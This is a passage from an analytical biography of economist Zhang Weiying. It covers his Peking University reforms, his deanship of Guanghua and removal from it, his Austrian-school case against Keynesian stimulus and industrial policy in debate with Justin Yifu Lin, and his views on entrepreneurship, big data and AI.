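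The university published a second draft in June 2003, without the dismissal quotas. Teachers with 25 years' service who were within ten years of retirement could now stay, and some associate professors could get tenure. Full professors no longer had to be able to teach in a foreign language, and outsiders were no longer guaranteed half of the vacancies. The May draft had required a third of each department's academic committee to come from renowned universities overseas; the university now only encouraged departments to invite outside professors. Departments in special fields could again hire their own new graduates. At a seminar at the China Center on 29 June, some participants complained that the changes had worn away the plan's "edges and corners".

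A third draft followed in the autumn with little publicity, and the university adopted the final plan on 10 February 2004. It gave existing staff more time, created a committee to hear appeals and no longer required a doctorate for promotion to full professor. Lecturers and most associate professors still had fixed terms and limited chances of promotion under it. In April the university advertised 95 professorial posts in 28 departments and institutes, its largest recruitment until then.

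Six years later, Yang concluded that the reforms had "almost fizzled out" and made little difference, but did not say how many teachers came from outside or had to leave. Luo Yan and Ye Fugui, in *中国大学制度变革* ("Institutional Change in Chinese Universities"), call the reform incomplete but an important breakthrough for university autonomy. Li Chunli and colleagues agree that Peking University never fully carried it out, but say that later reforms at other Chinese universities broadly followed Zhang's approach.

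Peking University's current rules, first passed in January 2014, divide academic posts into teaching and research, mainly teaching, and mainly research and technical work (Peking University, 2025). The final plan of 2004 had similar categories, so Yang's verdict looks somewhat premature, although the later rules may owe as much to foreign practice as to Zhang.

### Dean of Guanghua

Zhang published his case for the reform as a book, *The Logic of the University* (大学的逻辑), in 2004, and became dean of Guanghua two years later. Li Yining, who had wanted ownership reform before free prices, had led the school before him. Zhang had already been its executive associate dean for seven years, so it is hard to separate the changes he made as dean from those he had begun earlier.

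The Tsinghua biography credits him in general terms with promoting reform in business-school education. His CV lists courses for undergraduates, master's students and executives, and a vice-chairmanship of the national advisory committee on MBA education from 2008. These posts show his standing in the field, but neither source gives the figures on recruitment, promotion and research needed to judge whether Guanghua hired better scholars or taught better under him.

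### The removal

Zhang lost the deanship in December 2010. Cai Hongbin, an economist with a Stanford doctorate, was appointed to succeed him that month, according to Peking University's *Cai Hongbin* (2014). Zhang's curriculum vitae on the university's site records the end of his term but gives no reason for it.

On 14 December The Economic Observer reported an explanation that Zhang had lost the post because his radical views distracted him from his responsibilities as dean. A later summary of that report attributes this explanation to one teacher at the school. The China Story mentions rumours that he lost the post because of the views themselves. These are different reasons, because a university might replace a dean who spends too much time on public argument whatever side he takes.

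Zhang did have other commitments. He had been chief economist of the China Entrepreneurs Forum since 2001, and he became an independent director of Pudong Development Bank in 2010. He was also publicly attacking the government's economic stimulus. He had argued that a university president should be a professional manager who does not also do research, so he could hardly have dismissed a complaint about divided attention. But his outside work does not prove that he neglected the school.

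If Zhang was removed as dean for his political views, his appointment also needs explaining. According to the Tsinghua biography, an essay he published in March 2006 brought a national argument over reform to a climax, and he became dean that same year. After his removal he remained a professor at Guanghua and kept his post as assistant president for at least another year, so a general political punishment is unlikely. However, officials may have been willing to accept his opinions from a professor but not, after his attacks on the stimulus, from the dean of a leading business school.

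Zou Hengfu, a former Guanghua professor, published several extremely hostile articles about Zhang. In 2010, during an online craze for exposing celebrity fraud, people questioned Zhang's master's degree and academic awards, and he refuted the allegations. Either episode could have made him a less comfortable choice as dean, but any link to the decision is conjecture.

Zhang left Guanghua in the summer of 2014 for the National School of Development, which had grown out of the China Center for Economic Research in 2008. The school's Chinese curriculum vitae for him gives July as the date of the move, and the English one gives August. He returned to the institution he had helped found and was again a colleague of Justin Yifu Lin, his opponent in the debates over industrial policy.

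## Public arguments for the market, 2008–2026

In 2008 Zhang presented a paper on the rise of China's entrepreneurs at a conference in Chicago. When a participant remarked that he sounded like Friedrich Hayek, Zhang replied that he had always thought that way. Until then, according to Li Chunli and colleagues, he had considered himself a follower of Chicago-style neoclassical economics, which he had taught to a reading group as a student. Afterwards he promoted the Austrian school, whose economists, including Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, see the market as a process of discovery and stress the limits of what planners can know.

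### Chicago and the Austrians

The neoclassical and Austrian schools both favour free markets, but for different reasons. A neoclassical economist takes resources, tastes and technology as given and asks how prices allocate them. Hayek objected that nobody has all this information. Each person knows a little about his own circumstances, and prices convey enough of it for strangers to coordinate their plans. Mises added that without private owners trading machines and materials, these goods have no real prices, so a planner cannot tell whether a project produces more value than it uses up.

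The schools also disagree about what to do when a market fails. In the neoclassical model, the government can in principle correct the failure. Austrians see a gap between supply and demand as an opportunity for an entrepreneur to profit by closing it.

Mises Wire's *Austrian-Style Entrepreneurship Explains Much of China's Growth* summarises the Chicago paper. Zhang argued that talented people go wherever ability is best rewarded, which before reform meant government. Rural people could not get government jobs, so many became village leaders and later started township and village enterprises. By 1990 there were 17.5 million of these firms, with 88 million employees. Officials followed in the 1990s, with 120,000 leaving government for business in 1992 alone, and engineers and students returning from abroad came next. Zhang argued that this happened because property rights were replacing rights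 attached to official posts. Unlike an official, who has a reason to use his privileges before his term ends, an owner can keep or sell what he builds.

All of this follows from the ordinary neoclassical reasoning that people go where their ability earns most, so it does not require Hayek. Zhang has since described his 1980s articles on dual-track pricing and entrepreneurs as essentially applications of Mises and Hayek, but he was reading them in hindsight. A profile published by Peking University's National School of Development traces his admiration for Mises to his Oxford years, which suggests that 2008 was more a change of emphasis than a conversion. By September 2017 he was arguing that neoclassical economics studies an imaginary market and ignores entrepreneurs. Part of that criticism applies to his own thesis, which assumes that the probabilities of success are known.

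### Burying Keynesianism

China responded to the 2008 financial crisis with a stimulus of four trillion yuan. The reasoning came from John Maynard Keynes, who argued that when private spending collapses, government spending can employ workers and factories that would otherwise stand idle. Zhang, then dean of Guanghua, told a conference of entrepreneurs in 2009 that it was time to bury Keynesianism completely.

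His case rests on the Mises–Hayek theory of the business cycle. Suppose banks expand credit and the interest rate falls from 7% to 4%. A developer who would not have built a tower at 7% now starts one. But households have not cut their spending to save more, so the tower competes with consumer industries for the same labour and materials. Costs and interest rates rise, and the developer runs out of money. In this theory, a recession is the period when firms abandon such mistakes, and more cheap credit only prolongs the mistakes.

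Zhang applied the theory to the crisis. According to the Zhengzhou Evening News, he said in April 2009 that it came from too much money, investment and consumption. He compared the stimulus to a doctor prescribing morphine for a drug addict, and warned that if China did not let its economy adjust, a bigger bust would follow the small one. But he also advised the government in Zhengzhou to choose projects carefully, and said that if it was going to fund just anything, it might as well give people the money to spend. Handing out cash in a slump is a Keynesian remedy, and he later argued that officials cannot choose projects well.

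Tang (2009), in *The Fate of Keynesianism in the 21 century*, reports another of Zhang's arguments, that if stimulating demand could develop an economy, China would have reached communism long ago. Tang contrasts this with Paul Krugman's contemporary case for reviving Keynes. Zhang's remark does not refute Keynes, who was trying to put idle workers back to work, not to explain how poor countries become rich. The Austrian theory explains why some investments fail after a boom, but it explains less well why people in unrelated industries also lose their jobs.

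By 2012 some of his warnings looked right, and ministries were inviting him to speak less than two years after he lost the deanship. Mises Wire's *Austrian Influence* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with him that describes overcapacity in steel and solar power, and warehouses blocked by unsold copper. These examples support his view that much of the stimulus money would be badly invested, but they don't show that China would have done better without a stimulus. He also predicted a bigger bust, but growth slowed from about 2012 without collapsing. A defender of Zhang could cite the later housing slump, but he gave no date for the bust, so his forecast is hard to disprove.

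### Reputation and rights

Zhang argues that reputation can protect buyers who know less than sellers, a problem economists often cite to justify regulation. A firm that cheats loses customers, so a firm that expects to stay in business has a reason to be honest. In his view, regulation weakens this incentive, and the most regulated places have the most swindlers. He reasons that officials can change the rules, which makes the future less certain, and that bribing an official may be cheaper than earning customers' trust.

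That could be true without regulation being the cause, since governments may regulate more where cheating is common. Reputation also works better for restaurants, where customers return every week, than for medicines whose side effects appear after ten years.

In 2014 Zhang added an argument based on rights rather than efficiency. He wrote that individuals have basic rights that no worthwhile goal, including economic growth, can override. If so, an industrial policy could succeed and still be wrong. This argument is difficult to reconcile with his earlier defence of corruption as necessary to win officials' support for reform, because that defence judged the means by the end.

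In January 2015 the Cato Institute published *The Logic of the Market* in English. It quotes a magazine's report that Chinese media had labelled Zhang a spokesman for vested interests and even "an enemy of the people".

### The debate with Justin Yifu Lin

Zhang's best-known opponent, Justin Yifu Lin, grew up in Taiwan and defected to the mainland in 1979 by swimming across the strait. He earned his doctorate at Chicago and was the World Bank's chief economist from 2008 to 2012. Zhang and Lin had argued for two decades, and clashed publicly in July 2014 over government and the market. *产业政策存废之争与中国经济发展* ("The Dispute over Industrial Policy and China's Economic Development"; Li Chunli et al., 2017) dates Zhang and Lin's debate on industrial policy to 9 November 2016.

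*Debating China's Industrial Policy + Jordan in London* (Welch, 2024) introduces an analysis by Nancy Yu that sets out Lin's case. A country's comparative advantage, what it can make relatively cheaply, depends on its labour, capital and natural resources. A poor country with many workers should begin with industries such as textiles and move into steel and machinery as it accumulates capital. Lin thinks countries make this move too slowly if they rely on markets alone.

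One reason is that pioneers bear the cost of experiments that benefit everyone. Lin compared them to the first person to eat a crab. If the crab is poisonous, only he suffers, and either way the others learn whether to eat it. Suppose a new product costs 100 to develop and has a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 300 to the country, but imitators leave the pioneer with only 150. The expected gain to the country is 50, but the pioneer expects to lose 25 and does not try. Lin wants the state to make up the difference. He also wants it to provide things that no single firm can, such as highways and protection for intellectual property. He thinks it should concentrate on industries with a "latent" comparative advantage, where production costs are already low but poor infrastructure and other obstacles hold firms back.

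Zhang replied that officials do not know the numbers. If the chance of success is really 10%, the country's expected loss is 70, and a grant large enough to attract the pioneer encourages a wasteful investment. He argued that innovation follows no statistical law and that nobody knows in advance which route will work. A market lets many entrepreneurs try different routes, while a government concentrates the risk on a few.

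His other objection was that officials have careers and friends to consider, and that firms will compete for their favours. Zhang summed up the two problems as human ignorance and human shamelessness, which he had already used in a speech in November 2011 to explain disasters such as the Cultural Revolution. He was sure that the first person to eat a crab wanted a delicacy, not a subsidy. Subsidies, he said, attract people who pretend to eat crab while chewing a steamed bun. In the example, a firm could take a grant of 30, spend 5 on looking innovative and keep the rest.

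According to Sinification, Lin insisted that he did not advocate subsidies, though he spoke well of tax benefits. The distinction matters more than Zhang allowed, because a tax break on profits is worth nothing to a firm that never makes any, and so offers little reward for pretending to innovate. But officials would still have to decide which industries qualified.

### Two examples

Zhang uses China's 3G mobile network as an example to support his argument. The government adopted TD-SCDMA, a standard developed in China, against the advice of leading telecommunications companies and some officials. China Mobile built the network between 2008 and 2010. According to Zhang, the project had become a showcase for national innovation, so officials silenced critics and then hid the mistake by introducing 4G long before 3G was fully used. In 2014 the business magazine Caixin put the cost at 200 billion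 yuan.

This is the total cost, so it overstates the waste, and Chinese firms may have learned something useful from the work. Lin could also reply that his framework favors industries in which China has low costs, whereas the government seems to have chosen the standard partly to avoid depending on foreign technology. By Zhang's account, Lin did not deny that failed industrial policies vastly outnumber successful ones, and his remedy was to choose better. But that remedy does not answer Zhang's point about officials hiding a failure, because a better rule for choosing would not have stopped them.

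Highways are a stronger case for Lin. A factory that needs a road to the port to export cheaply will not build one for all its neighbours. Hayek accepted that governments should provide some public goods. Zhang mainly attacked selective measures, such as cheap loans, licences and tax breaks for chosen firms, so he could accept a road open to everyone without accepting industrial policy. This narrows the disagreement but does not remove it, because a government that can afford only one road must still guess which industries will grow along it.

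Lin also appealed to history, saying he had never seen a developing country catch up without industrial policy. Zhang answered that nobody has lived a long life without ever being ill, but illness does not cause longevity. Zhang was right that Lin needed to count the countries that tried industrial policy and stayed poor. But Zhang's treatment of Japan has a similar weakness. He credited its car industry to entrepreneurs such as Soichiro Honda, who resisted the state, and described successful government choices as lucky. No evidence could count in favour of industrial policy if every failure counts against it and every success is put down to luck.

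Zhang and Lin even disagreed about foreign capital. Zhang pointed out that foreign-invested firms produced half of China's exports, while Lin said foreign capital had never exceeded 10–15% of total investment. Both can be right if that small share went mostly into exporting.

Li Chunli and colleagues think Lin's and Zhang's positions can be reconciled, because Lin values entrepreneurs and Zhang accepts policies that help business in general. Yu notes that neither man discussed national security or political ambition. This proved a serious omission, because under Xi Jinping the state put more money into high technology, partly to make China self-reliant. If a government is willing to pay for independence, Zhang's argument about wasted money is not enough by itself to show that the policy is wrong.

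### The China model

In 2018 Zhang attacked the idea that a "China model" of strong government and state enterprise explained the country's growth. Pekingnology's *Chinese economy hinges on market reform & rule of law* quotes a 2019 version of the argument, in which he credits markets and the non-state sector and warns of stagnation if China stops expanding them. He has also revived the economist Yang Xiaokai's idea of a "latecomer's disadvantage". A poor country can grow quickly by copying foreign technology, but its early success may persuade its leaders that institutions in need of reform are working well.

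Critics of Zhang's earlier work had already argued the opposite. Li Chunli and colleagues cite one who thought the state could control the problems of government-led growth, including corruption. Another said an intervention should be judged by whether it is correct, not by how much the government intervenes. A defender of the China model could add that the state remained large throughout the boom. Zhang answers that growth came as the state retreated, so the retreat matters more than the state's size.

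The township and village enterprises are a problem for both sides. They grew outside the plan, as Zhang says, but by his own account they were privatised after 1992, so their first boom did not depend on full private ownership. His answer, in the Chicago paper, was that an economy can start to grow as long as property rights are becoming clearer. This is more plausible than his claim that a market economy and state ownership are incompatible, but it also means conceding that halfway arrangements can work for years.

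### Path and technique

In a speech on 30 August 2024, Zhang divided China's economic problems into questions of path (道) and technique (术). Path concerns whether to have markets with the rule of law or retreat towards planning and rule by individuals. Technique covers monetary policy, government spending and help for particular industries. He thought economists were discussing technique because the path was politically sensitive and because they had learned to do so from Keynesian theory.

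Zhang borrowed the distinction from calculus, where a function's first derivative shows whether it is rising or falling and its second derivative shows whether its slope is increasing or decreasing. He argues that good technique can slow a decline but not reverse it. The analogy is not quite right mathematically, because a steady improvement in the slope eventually changes the direction. For example, the function t² − 10t has a constant second derivative of 2, and it falls until t = 5 and then rises.

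Zhang makes a better argument from history, attributing China's three surges of growth to the reforms of 1984, Deng's southern tour in 1992 and entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, rather than to stimulus. Export growth rose from 15.4% a year in 1978–2001 to 27.2% a year between then and 2008. Annual wage growth rose less, from 11.8% in 1995–2000 to 14.4% in the decade after entry. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of membership from that of other changes in those years. Zhang blames the slowdown of the 2020s on entrepreneurs' fears for their property and personal safety, which cheaper loans would not relieve.

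Dual-track pricing is hard to place in this scheme. Statement's *The Entrepreneur, Not the Price*, based on a 2026 interview, presents it as a technique serving the larger decision to move towards a market. In the 2024 speech, however, Zhang listed its launch among the moves that settled the path. The two accounts are compatible if the path was letting market prices spread and the technique was keeping the old quotas in the meantime.

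### The entrepreneur and the unknown

Zhang published *Re-Understanding Entrepreneurship* with Cambridge University Press in 2024. In 2026 he was still a professor at the National School of Development and chief economist of the China Entrepreneurs Forum. He told Statement that economics should put the entrepreneur, rather than price, at its centre, because a product that does not exist yet has no price.

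Zhang distinguishes managerial decisions, which use known resources and technology to reach the best result, from entrepreneurial ones, which concern a future that the decision helps to create. Only about 5% of a firm's decisions may be entrepreneurial, but they matter most. The distinction draws on the economist Frank Knight, who separated risk, where probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Zhang's example is Intel, which reportedly declined to make chips for the first iPhone after a careful study found that the project would lose money. The phone sold far better than forecast.

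The story is memorable but one-sided, because it leaves out the imaginative products that careful studies correctly rejected. Zhang himself had mocked people who explain innovations only after they have succeeded.

He also argues that, besides profit, entrepreneurs want to build an organisation, prove themselves and create something new. In his view, this explains why many work harder as they grow richer. Another explanation is that their time becomes more valuable as their firms grow. Profit still matters in his theory, because a firm that cannot make a profit has not shown that it deserves the resources it uses.

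### Big data and artificial intelligence

In a speech quoted in Mises Wire's *Will "Big Data" Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?*, Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, predicted that planning would play a much larger role over the next 30 years because data would work like an X-ray machine for the economy. Zhang rejects such planning in his 2024 book, in a passage that DBx (2025) reproduces on the blog Cafe Hayek. He argues that big data comes from countless free choices in the market, so if everyone obeyed government orders, the data would disappear. Xu Chenggang (2018) made much the same argument in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* ("Artificial Intelligence, Industrial Revolution and Institutions"). The argument works against complete planning but is weaker against a state that lets consumers choose and uses their purchases to direct production. Wang and Li, in *Big Data, Platform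 Economy and Market Competition*, propose a mixed system of roughly this kind, which they call a plan-oriented market economy.

In the Statement interview, Zhang extended his case to artificial intelligence. He said that machine learning uses statistical regression to extrapolate from past data, which suits management, while entrepreneurs imagine things that do not yet appear in any data. He expects AI to save people time, but warns that relying on its answers could weaken their judgement.

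The claim that AI only extrapolates now looks too strong, because AI systems had proved major new theorems by late 2026. In "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026), Terence Tao reports heavily AI-assisted proofs about the equations of fluid flow. But these theorems do not test whether a planner with AI could have foreseen the iPhone, because a proof can be checked against fixed rules, while the value of a new product depends on what people choose once they can buy it.
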